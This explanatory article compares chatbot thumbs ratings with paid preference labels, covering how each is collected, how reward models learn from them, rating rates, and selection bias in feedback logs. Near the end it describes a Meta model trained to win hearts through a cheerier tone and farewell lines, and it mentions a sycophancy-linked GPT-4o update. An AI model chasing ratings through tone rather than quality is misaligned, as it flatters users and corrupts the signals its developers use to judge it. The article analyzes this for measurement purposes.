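# How informative thumbs ratings are compared with curated preference labels

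## How thumbs ratings and curated preference labels are made

Companies that build chat models need human judgements of the models' responses, partly to find out whether a new version is better than the old one and partly to train the next one. Thumbs ratings come from users of the product, who can choose to press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down icon near each response. Curated preference labels come from contractors or subject experts, whom the company pays to compare two or more responses to the same prompt and pick the best. These raters follow written guidelines, and the company does some checking of their work.

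Thumbs ratings cost almost nothing to collect and come from the product's users, while curated labels are slow and expensive to produce. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on that training method, puts a smaller contract for curated data at around $500,000, with deliveries spread over about six weeks. A developer who already has a large log of thumbs ratings would want to know how far it can replace paid labels. That depends on what the ratings measure, how informative they are about it, and which paid labels they are compared with. The choice of paid labels is easy to overlook, but it matters because they differ a good deal.

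### A response in the product

Suppose a user asks a chat model for a Python script that renames photos by date, and the model writes one. The user's message and the model's response make up one turn. The user copies the script, runs it, and most likely moves on without rating the response.

What happens after a user presses a thumb depends on the product and the year. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, documented ChatGPT's feedback screens. In May 2023, either thumb opened a box for a written comment, with a few checkboxes. By May 2024, a thumb down opened a menu of reasons instead, which suggests that a thumb down alone can mean several things. Users could not change their feedback after sending it.

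The company receives more than the thumbs rating itself. According to Google's *Feedback* policy for its AI Studio developer tool, the record includes the prompts and responses, any uploaded files, the rating, any reason or comment, and the model and settings that produced the response. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that a single rating may allow the company to train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training in general. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that the company also keeps the whole conversation, for up to five years. Anthropic removes the link to the user's ID before using the feedback and does not combine it with the user's other conversations. This helps protect privacy but probably makes it hard to tell whether two hundred ratings came from two hundred people or from a dozen.

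So the log entry for the photo script contains the conversation, a thumbs rating on one response, and perhaps a comment. It does not show what the user would have thought of a different script, or whether this one worked, unless the user mentioned it.

Some products let users react positively to a response but not negatively. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe Meta's AI chatbot, where a user can press and hold on a response to give it a heart. For training, they labelled a response 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it had not, so a response with no reaction counted as negative. In a log of thumbs ratings, a 0 normally means that a user pressed thumbs down, and a response with no rating has no label. Comparing two logs therefore requires knowing which convention each one follows.

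### The same request in annotation

Now suppose the developer sends the photo request to paid workers. One of the better documented procedures is Nvidia's, described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). Nvidia took prompts from two public collections of real chatbot conversations and generated two new responses to each, using two different models from a pool of 17. In longer conversations it also replaced the model's earlier replies, so the annotators judged exchanges that had never taken place in exactly that form. Because the annotators didn't rate the response the original user saw, that user's thumbs rating can't be compared with the paid label.

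An annotator first checks whether to skip the task. The guidelines exclude prompts that contain personal information, ask for medical, legal or financial advice, seek unsafe content, or depend on events after July 2024. Users of a live product often send such prompts, so the curated set also has gaps, though its guidelines state what they are.

The annotator then scores each response from 1 to 5 on correctness, coherence, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness. Next, the annotator compares the responses by choosing one of seven answers: either response is slightly better, better or much better, or neither is valid. The annotator justifies the choice in 10 to 50 words. Annotators may use a search engine to check facts but may not use AI tools. Under the guidelines, overall helpfulness matters most, followed by correctness and then clarity, and length should matter only when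 everything else is tied. For code, annotators also consider whether the script has enough comments and follows an established style. A well-commented photo script might therefore beat one without comments, even if the user only wanted the photos renamed and would have liked both equally.

Three to five people judged each pair independently. Annotators of code needed work experience in software engineering, and those who judged science questions needed a relevant degree. Wang and colleagues then dropped any pair for which even one annotator had called both responses invalid. For each remaining pair, they kept the three answers closest to each other, and discarded the pair if those three still lay more than two points apart. For example, suppose five annotators answer −2, −2, −1, +1 and +3, where negative numbers favour the first response. The three closest answers are −2, −2 and −1, and their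 average rounds to −2, so the final label is "Response 1 is better". The label doesn't reflect the two annotators who preferred the second response. Agreement figures for such data are calculated after this filtering.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an older procedure, which OpenAI used to produce InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors through a screening test, trained them, wrote detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Each contractor ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and the contractors had to infer what the customer wanted, skipping a prompt if the task was very unclear. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the contractors' reading could differ from what the customer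 meant. The instructions also changed during the project. Contractors were told to prioritize helpfulness to the user when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. The same contractor could therefore have followed the instructions correctly at both stages and ranked the same two responses in opposite orders.

The user of the photo script knows what the request was for and what happened when the script ran, which the annotators don't. But the annotators are accountable to the developer, who can choose which items they judge, have a second person judge the same item, and drop workers who do badly. With thumbs ratings, users decide which turns get a label, and nobody reviews the result.

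### How each label trains a reward model

Developers can use both kinds of label to train a reward model, which gives a response to a prompt a single numerical score. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs the score instead of text. Developers use the scores to choose among candidate responses, compare versions of a chat model before release, and guide reinforcement learning, in which the chat model writes responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

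A choice between two responses to the same prompt is a pairwise comparison. The standard way to learn from it is the Bradley-Terry model, which converts the gap between two scores into a probability. If scripts A and B have the scores r_A and r_B, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

With r_A = 2.0 and r_B = 0.5, the probability that A beats B is 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)), or about 0.818. Training tries to minimize the loss, which is −ln P(chosen beats rejected). If the annotator chose A, the loss is −ln 0.818, about 0.20. If the annotator chose B, it is −ln 0.182, about 1.70, and training moves the two scores much further. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that most developers use only which response won and discard whether it was "slightly" or "much" better.

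The number of preference pairs can overstate how much information a dataset contains. A contractor who ranks nine responses to a prompt produces 36 pairs, but they all share that prompt and one person's taste. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled such pairs into the training data as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted, so they kept all the pairs from each prompt together instead.

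A thumbs rating is a pointwise label: it judges one response on its own. With no second score to subtract, the usual choice is the binary cross-entropy loss. The score r first becomes an estimated probability of a thumb up, p = 1 / (1 + exp(−r)). With y = 1 for a thumb up and y = 0 for a thumb down,

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

If the photo script scores r = 0.8, then p is about 0.69. A thumbs-up gives a loss of 0.37, and a thumbs-down gives a loss of 1.17.

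Setting r_B = 0 in the Bradley-Terry formula gives the formula for p, so a thumbs rating amounts to a comparison with a fixed threshold of zero. But users have different thresholds. We can write the score as q + c, where q is the quality of the response and c is whatever else affects the odds of a thumb up, such as a pleasant topic or a generous rater. When one person compares two responses to the same prompt, c is the same for both and cancels out, but it remains in a pointwise label. For a response with q = 0.8, the chance of a thumb up is 0.69 when c = 0 and 0.33 when the user is grumpy and c = −1.5.

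Pairwise comparisons alone cannot show whether both responses are good or both are useless, because adding the same constant to every score leaves every Bradley-Terry probability unchanged. A thumbs down has the advantage of indicating that the user thought the response was bad.

Either kind of label can also be wrong. *CleanRM* (2026) analyzes the pointwise case, in which some labels are the opposite of the correct one. If this happens with probability ρ, called the flip rate, the expected loss is the loss under the correct label plus ρ times the difference between the losses under the wrong and the correct label. Suppose the photo script deserves a thumb up, the loss is 0.37 under that label and 0.80 higher under a thumb down, and ρ is 0.2. The expected loss is then 0.37 + 0.2 × 0.80, or 0.53. The flip rate may vary from item to item, and in general it can't be determined from the noisy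 labels alone. *CleanRM* therefore assumes a small set of clean labels alongside the large noisy one, and careful paid labels are the obvious candidate for the clean set.

Production systems often use both kinds of feedback. Han and colleagues trained one reward model on a million responses with and without hearts, using binary cross-entropy, and another on experts' pairwise comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry loss. Because hearts are rare, they raised the share of hearted responses in the training data to 10 percent. The resulting score can still rank responses, but without a correction it overstates the chance of a heart. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production system in which a model that predicts thumbs up helps rank candidate responses, alongside a separate reward model for preferences. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company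 added thumbs data as a reward signal in training an April 2025 update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model.

### Two other signals from users

ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two responses to the same message and asks which is better. This is a pairwise comparison, like most curated labels, but it comes from the person who made the request, who has no guidelines to follow. Unlike a thumbs rating, it starts with a prompt from the product. In a post on OpenAI's user forum, *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, one user reports deleting the chat whenever the question "Which response do you prefer?" appears. OpenAI treats these choices as a separate measure from thumbs in its A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different model versions. The French government's comparison site, described in *compar:IA* (2026), offers both kinds of feedback on one screen. Visitors talk to two unnamed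 models at once and can react to single messages or vote for one of the two conversations.

It is hard to check the quality of users' choices between two responses. Companies test paid annotators by asking questions with known answers or by giving them the same item twice. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, point out that a platform can do neither with its users, since it does not control what they ask and cannot make them answer again. They instead draw the two responses from models of unequal strength. If a fully attentive user would prefer the stronger model with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η, between 0 and 1, picks it with probability 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2). With μ = 0.7 and η = 0.5, that probability is 60 percent. It would also be 60 percent for a fully attentive user with μ = 0.6, so the method needs an outside estimate of μ. Cai and Li suggest getting one from a few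 dozen comparisons labelled by engineers or language experts. The method cannot be applied to thumbs ratings, because each rating concerns a single response.

The other signal is approval or complaint in the user's next message, which has to be interpreted. *WildReward* (2026) uses a language model to classify each follow-up message as negative, neutral or positive, so the label depends on the classifier as well as the user. But it can exist where a thumbs rating does not, because a user who complains that a script overwrote their photos may never rate the response.

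## Counting how many turns are rated

The rating rate is the number of responses that received a thumbs rating divided by the number that users could have rated. If a product shows 10,000 responses in a day and users rate ten of them, the rate is 0.1%.

### Responses, conversations and users

Published figures often give the share of conversations or users with a rating, rather than the share of turns, and this can make the rate several times higher. BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to the American public in 2022, has figures for all three. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, report that 31% of its users gave at least one thumb and that 19% of conversations contained one. But users rated only about 4% of the chatbot's messages (the paper's tables imply between 3.9% and 4.5%). A single thumb makes a whole conversation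 count as rated, and the average conversation contained about 12 messages from the chatbot.

The gap is similar in a workplace product where ratings are much rarer. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied a coding assistant that Google's developers use internally. Over nine weeks in spring 2025, a sample of 372 developers had about 36,000 turns with it in 6,300 conversations. They rated roughly 200 turns (0.6%), in about 120 conversations (2%). The sample excluded anyone who had made ten requests or fewer, so the figures describe regular users.

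Even "messages" can be ambiguous, because the count may include users' messages as well as the assistant's responses. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* describes a one-month pilot in which 28 senior physicians used an assistant that retrieves documents from patients' records. The log contained 1,630 messages and 47 items of feedback, a rate of 2.9%. If half of those messages were the physicians' own, the rate per response was nearly 6%.

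The share of users who have ever rated anything can be far higher than any of these. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey of 526 ChatGPT users, only 78 appear to have been asked why they had never given a thumbs rating, which would mean that about 85% had given at least one. Of the 78, 27 said they hadn't known about the option and 21 said they lacked the time or interest.

Ratings per response is the best measure for comparing products, because ratings per conversation go up when conversations get longer, even if users are no more inclined to rate.

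### Rates in different products

The lowest published rate comes from Meta's AI chatbot, where Han and colleagues found that about 0.1% of model messages received a heart. Thumbs ratings might be somewhat more common in the same product because they can also express disapproval.

Users rate a much larger share of responses from clinical assistants. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) covers AI Consult, a tool that reviews clinicians' decisions during patient visits at 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Kenya. Clinicians rated 19,493 of its 155,450 responses, or 12.5%. In *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots*, which tested chatbots for rheumatology patients, users rated 2,671 of 6,291 responses, or 42.5%.

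Coverage can be nearly complete when giving feedback is part of the task. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) describes a trial that asked its 11 participants for feedback after each completed analysis. They submitted 96 feedback items for 111 conversations (86.5%), and individual rates ranged from 67% to 100%. The share of analyses that received feedback was probably higher, because one analysis could take several conversations.

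The setting probably explains these differences more than the quality of the responses does. Penda's managers actively promoted AI Consult to a fixed group of staff, and the rheumatology users were taking part in an evaluation, while a consumer product has neither advantage. Novelty may also matter. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) reported thumbs on 6.6% of turns for the smaller version of the model and 7.0% for the larger one in an early analysis, when Meta was using a few advertisements to attract its first users. Both rates are well above the roughly 4% in the later, larger dataset, although the two groups of users may have differed in other ways.

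Some very large collections of ratings can't be used to estimate how often users rate. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analyzed 563,612 rated interactions with Anthropic's Claude over 14 months. Nearly every month contains about 42,857 of them, which is one fourteenth of 600,000. The researchers evidently drew an equal sample from each month, so the counts don't reflect the rating rate. *Working with AI* (2025) uses 100,000 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot that each contain at least one thumbs rating. These conversations also come from a larger pool of unstated size, and the study keeps them separate from its main sample because rated conversations may be unusual.

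### An estimate for ChatGPT

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) does not give the share of turns that are rated, but its figures allow a rough estimate. The calculation here is not OpenAI's.

The study puts ChatGPT's traffic at 451 million messages a day in June 2024 and 2,627 million a day in June 2025. The total for the year depends on how the growth was spread. If traffic rose by the same number of messages each day, the average was

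(451 + 2,627) / 2 = 1,539 million a day,

or about 560 billion over the year. If it rose by the same percentage each day, more of the growth came late, and the average was

(2,627 − 451) / ln(2,627 / 451) ≈ 1,235 million a day,

or about 450 billion.

To test a classifier, Chatterji and colleagues drew one in every 10,000 conversations from this period. The sample should contain between 45 and 56 million messages, and it included roughly 60,000 rated responses that met the study's conditions. That gives a rating rate between 0.11% and 0.13%, close to Meta's figure for hearts.

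This rate is probably too low, because the study counted a rated response only if the user then sent another message, so it missed every rating on the last turn of a conversation. In Google's coding assistant, about one turn in six is the last. If ChatGPT were similar, and users rated last turns as often as others, the true rate would be about a fifth higher. But users may rate last turns more often. Han and colleagues noticed that users often give a heart to end a conversation warmly. If half of ChatGPT's thumbs came on last turns, the true rate would be around 0.24%.

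The study's main samples also exclude logged-out users, users who had opted out of training, users who gave their age as under 18, deleted conversations and banned accounts. If the same exclusions applied here, the sample held fewer messages than the traffic figures imply, which would again make the true rate higher. None of these corrections seems likely to bring the rate near 1%.

### What a low rate means for a large and a small product

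If users rated 0.1% of turns, ChatGPT's traffic in June 2025 would produce about 2.6 million ratings a day, while a product with 10,000 turns a day would get ten.

Suppose the smaller product's developer wants to know what share of ratings are thumbs up. The number of ratings needed for a 95% margin of error of d is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²,

where p is the share of thumbs up. In Chatterji and colleagues' sample, p was 86%. With p = 0.86 and d = 0.05, n comes to about 185, so the developer would wait 18 or 19 days to know the share within five percentage points. With AI Consult's rating rate of 12.5%, the same product would collect that many in under four hours.

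Collecting enough ratings on one kind of request takes much longer. About 4.2% of ChatGPT messages concern computer programming. If the smaller product had the same mix, it would handle 420 programming turns a day and receive one rating on them every two or three days, so collecting 185 ratings would take about 440 days. ChatGPT would receive about 110,000 ratings on programming turns every day.

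Comparing two versions of a model is also slow. If the new version lowers approval from 86% to 83%, the developer needs about 2,280 ratings of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. At ten ratings a day in total, collecting them takes 15 months, by which time both versions will probably be obsolete.

Low rating rates can make it hard even for large companies to measure how much a new model has improved. In one of Meta's A/B tests, each version of the model answered about a million prompts. The existing version received hearts at a rate of 0.1%, or about 1,000 in total, and one new version received about 97 more, an increase of 9.7%. This suggests that the new version did better, but the 95% confidence interval that Han and colleagues calculated for the difference is wide, running from 0.00073 to 0.0187 percentage points, or a relative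 increase of 0.7% to 19%.

All these margins cover only chance variation. They don't account for possible differences between rated and unrated turns, and a larger log would not remove those differences.

### Whether a few users supply most of the ratings

The calculations above also assume that the ratings are independent. Han and colleagues' interval treats each prompt as a separate trial, although the test assigned users, not prompts, to the versions. If some users give hearts freely and others never do, the real uncertainty is larger.

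Some indirect evidence suggests that ratings cluster. In Google's coding assistant, 200 ratings fell in about 120 different conversations, whereas ratings scattered at random would have fallen in nearly 200. BlenderBot 3's rated conversations averaged between two and three ratings each, and 69% of its users gave none. A minority of users therefore supplied all of BlenderBot 3's ratings, but these figures don't show whether a small fraction of that minority supplied most of them.

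A developer whose log includes user IDs can check this. Suppose 185 ratings came from 20 people, an average of 9.25 each, and two ratings by the same person have a correlation of 0.3. The standard correction divides the number of ratings by 1 + (9.25 − 1) × 0.3, or about 3.5. The 185 ratings are then about as informative as 53 from different people, and the margin of error grows from five percentage points to about nine. The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, but the developer could estimate it from the log.

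### How much information one rating can carry

A thumbs rating is less informative when nearly all ratings are the same. If 99% of ratings are thumbs up, one more thumbs up is hardly news. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If a share p of ratings are thumbs up, the average information per rating is at most

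H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The entropy H is 1 bit for an even split and 0.58 bits for ChatGPT's split of 86% thumbs up to 14% thumbs down. A thumbs up carries 0.22 bits and a thumbs down 2.84, so one thumbs down is about 13 times as informative as one thumbs up. These figures are upper limits because the formula counts a mistaken click as much as a considered judgement.

Approval varies widely between products, and so does this limit:

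| Product | Responses rated | Thumbs up, as a share of ratings | Maximum bits per rating | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3 | 3.9% to 4.5% | about 50% | 1.00 | Xu and colleagues |
| Hospital records assistant | 2.9% of messages | 53% | 1.00 | *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* |
| Claude | unknown | 79.8% | 0.73 | Sharma and colleagues |
| ChatGPT | 0.11% to 0.13% (estimate) | 86% | 0.58 | Chatterji and colleagues |
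| Rheumatology chatbots | 42.5% | 92.9% | 0.37 | *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots* |
| AI Consult | 12.5% | 94.5% | 0.31 | *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* |

AI Consult's clinicians rated about 100 times the share of responses that ChatGPT's users did, but each of their ratings carries at most about half as much information. This maximum can also fall over time, as it did for Claude, from 0.71 bits to 0.64, when its approval rate rose from 80.8% in March 2025 to 83.7% in October.

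Meta counts every response without a heart as a negative, so every response gets a label, but at a heart rate of 0.1% each label carries at most 0.011 bits. A paid comparison between two responses can carry a full bit if the developer shuffles their order, since each position should then win about half the time. On this measure alone, 100 such comparisons can hold as much information as about 170 ChatGPT thumbs.

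### Feedback in users' messages

Users express approval and annoyance in their messages far more often than through thumbs. The best comparison comes from Google's coding assistant, because it covers the same developers and turns. Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the sentiment of each message that followed a response. The model tended to misclassify the error logs that developers often paste in as complaints, so when it marked a message as negative, the researchers ran it again on only the human-written part. They found positive or negative sentiment in about 8% of turns, more than 13 times the share with a thumbs rating.

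Other estimates come from WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users of a free chatbot agreed to share. In Shi, Wang and colleagues' *WildFeedback* (2024), a language model found that 5.7% of 628,467 messages expressed satisfaction (8,186) or dissatisfaction (27,711). *WildReward* found feedback in 18% of a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages.

Part of the gap arises because *WildReward* leaves the first message of each conversation out of its total, since that message can't be feedback on anything. Doing the same for *WildFeedback* raises its figure to about 7.5%, assuming its total counts only users' messages. Most of the remaining gap is in negative feedback, which makes up 5.8% of messages in *WildFeedback* and 17% in *WildReward* with first messages excluded. Positive feedback makes up 1.7% and 1%. Someone who writes "make it shorter" may be complaining or just taking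 the next step, and the two classifiers seem to differ on which of these messages count as complaints.

Estimates of how many conversations contain feedback differ widely. Shi and colleagues report feedback in 12.8% of conversations with more than one turn. They appear to have added the satisfied conversations to the dissatisfied ones, which would count any conversation with both twice, so the true share could be as low as 9.1%. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) found feedback in 485 of the first 1,000 such conversations in WildChat, roughly four times the share Shi and colleagues report, and in 454 of the first 1,000 in LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection. The extraction method therefore seems to affect the count more than the choice between these two collections does.

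Researchers can also define positive feedback broadly. *WildReward*'s final training set contains 186,000 labelled responses, and the paper's figures imply that about 55,000 (29%) are positive, although only 1% of follow-up messages express clear approval. The share is higher largely because *WildReward* also counts relevant follow-up questions as positive, treating them as a sign of engagement. It then relabels another 12,310 neutral cases as positive because the user had approved of a nearby response on a similar topic.

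Written feedback is also positive much less often than thumbs ratings are. Positive messages make up 23% of the feedback in *WildFeedback*, 6% in *WildReward*'s sample and about 12% in Google's coding assistant, compared with 86% of thumbs ratings in ChatGPT. Nam and colleagues suggest this is because users have to point out a problem to get a better response but gain nothing by giving praise.

However, by July 2025 OpenAI's classifier of follow-up messages in ChatGPT marked more than four times as many interactions good as bad. OpenAI has not disclosed the instructions it gave the classifier, and the classifier's labels barely matched those of human annotators, with a kappa of 0.14 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect). The annotators, who saw the users' messages but not the responses, agreed with each other little better, at 0.20. With agreement that low, the four-to-one ratio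 is weak evidence that satisfied messages outnumber complaints.

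## Estimating what the unrated turns hide

When users rate about one response in a thousand, a developer who judges the product by its logged ratings is assuming that the other 999 responses were about as good. That assumption may be wrong, because rated turns can differ systematically from unrated ones. The resulting error is called selection bias, and its size depends on why users rate some turns and skip others.

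### Two kinds of missing rating

Suppose users rate answers about code twice as often as they rate poems, but within each topic they are as likely to rate a bad response as a good one. Code is then overrepresented among the rated turns. The developer can correct for this because the topic of every turn is on record, rated or not. Statisticians call the absent ratings "missing at random". The name is confusing because the gaps follow a pattern, but that pattern depends only on things the developer can see.

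Suppose users who like a poem rate it more often than users who dislike it. The chance of a rating then depends on the user's opinion of the poem, which the developer has no record of when the poem goes unrated. The ratings are therefore missing not at random, and sorting the turns by topic doesn't correct for this.

There is little evidence from chatbots on how unrated turns differ from rated ones. The best experiment comes from research on recommender systems, which use people's voluntary ratings to predict what songs or films they will like. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) compared the ratings that listeners of Yahoo's internet radio service gave by choice with those the same people gave ten randomly chosen songs in a survey. Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer among the random songs. When a listener had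 rated the same song both ways, the two ratings agreed well, so the survey setting probably doesn't explain the difference. Part of the difference arises because listeners could steer the station towards music they liked. Chatbot users have less control over what they get, so the gap may be smaller for thumbs ratings.

### What affects whether users rate

About 94% of the radio listeners said they rated songs they loved "very often", compared with 78% for songs they hated and 37% for songs they felt neutral about. If chatbot users are similar, an adequate but dull answer is the least likely to get a thumb. *Learning From Missing Data Using Selection Bias in Movie Recommendation* (Vernade and Cappé, 2015) also found that the higher the score people would give a film, the more likely they were to rate it.

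It is less clear whether satisfied or dissatisfied chatbot users rate more often. In 40,000 sessions with AI assistants, *UXBench* (2026) counted 65 explicit dislikes, 10,337 repeated requests and 4,773 rephrased ones. If even one in ten of these repeated or rephrased requests was a complaint, such complaints outnumbered the dislikes by more than 20 to one. But satisfied users may rate just as rarely, so these counts don't show which group rates more often. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) assume that dissatisfied users rate more often. They cite a deployed system where quality was estimated at 34% from feedback and 83% after correction. The corrected figure appears to come from a statistical adjustment, not from labels on random turns, so it is weak evidence. The direction may well differ between products.

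Whether a turn gets rated also depends on its topic. Han and colleagues found that hearts cluster in conversations where users bond with the AI, in recommendations and in personal writing, while refusals rarely get one even when refusing was right. Satisfaction also varies by topic. Using OpenAI's noisy classifier of follow-up messages, Chatterji and colleagues found more than seven good interactions for each bad one in self-expression, but only 2.7 in technical help and 1.7 in multimedia. If users rate friendly chats more readily than image requests, the log will overstate overall approval even when the ratings within each topic are representative.

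There is less evidence about which kinds of people rate. *Synthetic Nearest Neighbors* (2026), a study of missing ratings, assumes in its simulation that a core of film enthusiasts rate many films, but does not measure this. The mix of raters can also change. *Who's in Charge?* found that conversations with the potential to distort users' beliefs or decisions became more common in Claude's feedback data, and it lists a shift in who gives feedback as one possible explanation.

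A turn's position in the conversation also seems to affect whether users give feedback on it. In Meta's data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. Nam and colleagues found that conversations with Google's coding assistant lasted about ten turns when sentiment was negative, six when it was positive and four when it was neutral. If every user gave one thumb per conversation, they would rate about one turn in ten when unhappy and one in four when neutral. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that written feedback was more common in later turns in LMSYS-Chat-1M but more evenly spread in WildChat.

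### A log that overstates quality

Suppose 70% of a product's responses are good. Users give a thumbs up to 0.12% of the good responses and a thumbs down to 0.05% of the bad ones, and they never press the wrong thumb. These numbers are invented, but the resulting log looks much like ChatGPT's. A million responses would produce

700,000 × 0.0012 = 840 thumbs up and
300,000 × 0.0005 = 150 thumbs down.

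Approval in the log is 840 / 990, or 84.8%, which is about 15 points too high. The usual 95% margin of error is 2.2 points, so the developer would be confident that the true share lies between about 83% and 87%. With 100 million responses, the margin would shrink to 0.2 points around the same wrong figure. Persuading everyone to rate ten times as often wouldn't correct the figure either, because satisfied users would still be 2.4 times as likely to rate.

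We can work out how many random labels this log is worth by comparing mean squared errors, where the error is the distance between the estimate and the truth. For n correct labels on randomly chosen responses, the mean squared error is the variance of a single label divided by n, or 0.7 × 0.3 / n = 0.21 / n. For the log, it is the squared bias plus some chance variation, which fades as the log grows. The squared bias is 0.148², or about 0.022, and it stays. The two are equal when

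n = 0.21 / 0.022 ≈ 10.

However many thumbs ratings the log contains, they estimate the share of good responses about as accurately as labels on ten randomly chosen responses would, so the log's effective sample size for this estimate is about ten.

The developer can't detect this problem from the log alone. The odds of a thumbs up are 840 to 150, or 5.6, which is the true odds of a good response (70 to 30, or 2.33) multiplied by 2.4, the ratio of the two rating rates. But the odds would also be 5.6 if both rates were equal and 85% of responses were good, or if dissatisfied users were 2.4 times as likely to rate and 93% were good. As Morandi and Viswanathan put it, there are two equations and three unknowns. The developer knows the number of thumbs up and thumbs down, but not the share of good responses or either rating rate.

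### Meng's analysis of large samples

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived a formula for the error of any sample average:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population in the sample, σ is the standard deviation of what we want to measure, and ρ is the correlation between an item's value and its presence in the sample. The formula is exact if the recorded values are correct. In the example above, f is 0.00099, σ is 0.458 and ρ is 0.0102, which gives 0.148 again. So a correlation of about 0.01, which many analysts would dismiss as negligible, is enough to make the estimate wrong by about 15 points.

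The effective sample size is at most about f / (1 − f) divided by ρ², which is again about ten. Meng applied this to the 2016 US presidential election, where a large survey suggested a ρ of about −0.005 for reported votes for Donald Trump. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, would be about as accurate as 400 answers from a simple random sample. Meng and co-authors later found that large unrepresentative surveys had significantly overestimated COVID-19 vaccination in the United States.

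A sample contains no direct information about its ρ, since everyone in it responded. But once the truth is known, as it is after an election, anyone can calculate ρ. Meng suggests using past values of ρ to judge how wrong the next survey could be.

### When the bias cancels in an A/B test

A developer often wants to know only which of two versions is better, and then the bias may not matter. If satisfied users are 2.4 times as likely to rate as dissatisfied users, and this holds for both versions, the bias multiplies each version's odds of approval by 2.4 and cancels when the developer compares them. Suppose a new version raises the share of good responses from 70% to 75%. Approval in the log then rises from 84.8% to 87.8%. The measured gain is three points instead of five, but the direction is right, and the true odds and the logged odds both rise by 29%.

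Counting thumbs up per response shown also works. The rate rises 7%, from 0.084% to 0.090%, and the share of good responses rises by the same proportion.

Random assignment gives both versions similar users, whereas this month's raters may differ from last year's. But users who see different responses may still differ in which turns they choose to rate. Suppose the new version is no better than the old one but ends its answers with a cheerful line that leads satisfied users to rate 0.15% of good responses instead of 0.12%. Approval rises to 87.5%, almost as much as it did after the real improvement. Even if the share of good responses fell to 66%, approval would be 85.3%, still higher than before.

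Something like this may have happened at Meta. The version that Han and colleagues trained hardest to earn hearts received 28% more of them than the existing version. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. The extra farewells alone would raise the rate of hearts by only about 2%, since messages containing "bye" were about twice as likely to get one. The new version was also more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions, and its largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Users may have liked this version more, or its tone may have made them more likely to press the heart when they were equally satisfied, and the rate of hearts can't distinguish between the two.

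The developer can partly check whether a change is a real improvement by measuring thumbs down as a share of all responses. In the example, the real improvement lowers that share from 0.015% to 0.0125%, while the cheerful line leaves it unchanged. The check fails if the new version also changes how likely dissatisfied users are to leave a rating.

Another problem with long tests is that users leave. In Google's coding assistant, users who wrote more negative messages in one four-week period were slightly less likely to return in the next (the correlation between sentiment and returning was 0.15). Approval of a worse version could therefore recover because its unhappiest users had left.

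### Asking about random turns

A developer can pick turns at random and ask users to rate them, much as the radio study did with songs. If 70% of responses are good, estimating that share with a 95% margin of error of five percentage points takes about 323 ratings. If one user in five answers, the developer needs to send about 1,600 rating requests. That would take 16 days for a product with 10,000 turns a day if the developer asked about 1% of them.

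Some bias returns if satisfied users are more likely to answer. If 25% of satisfied users and 20% of dissatisfied ones responded, measured approval would be 74.5%. That is still much less biased than 84.8%, and the cap on the effective sample size would rise from about ten to about 105.

The main drawback of prompting users for ratings is that it annoys them. Nam and colleagues attribute the low rating rate in their data to users' unwillingness to interrupt their work, and a prompt forces that interruption. Some users may press either thumb just to dismiss the prompt.

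### Weighting the ratings

Weighting needs no new ratings. The developer estimates how likely users are to rate each kind of turn, then weights each rating by the inverse of that chance. Suppose half of a product's turns are code and half are poems, and 60% of the code and 80% of the poems are good, so 70% of all turns are good. If users rate 0.2% of the code and 0.05% of the poems, only 64% of the ratings will be positive. Counting each poem rating four times raises the estimate to 70%.

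Weighting ratings by topic works only if, within each topic, users are equally likely to rate good and bad responses. Morandi and Viswanathan tested this method on a public dataset in which GPT-4 had scored every response. They treated those scores as the truth, hid most of them and simulated users who rate selectively. When only topic affected the chance of a rating, weighting reduced the error from 2.5 points to 0.2. When dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to rate as satisfied users, the raw average was 36 points too low and the weighted average was 25 points too low.

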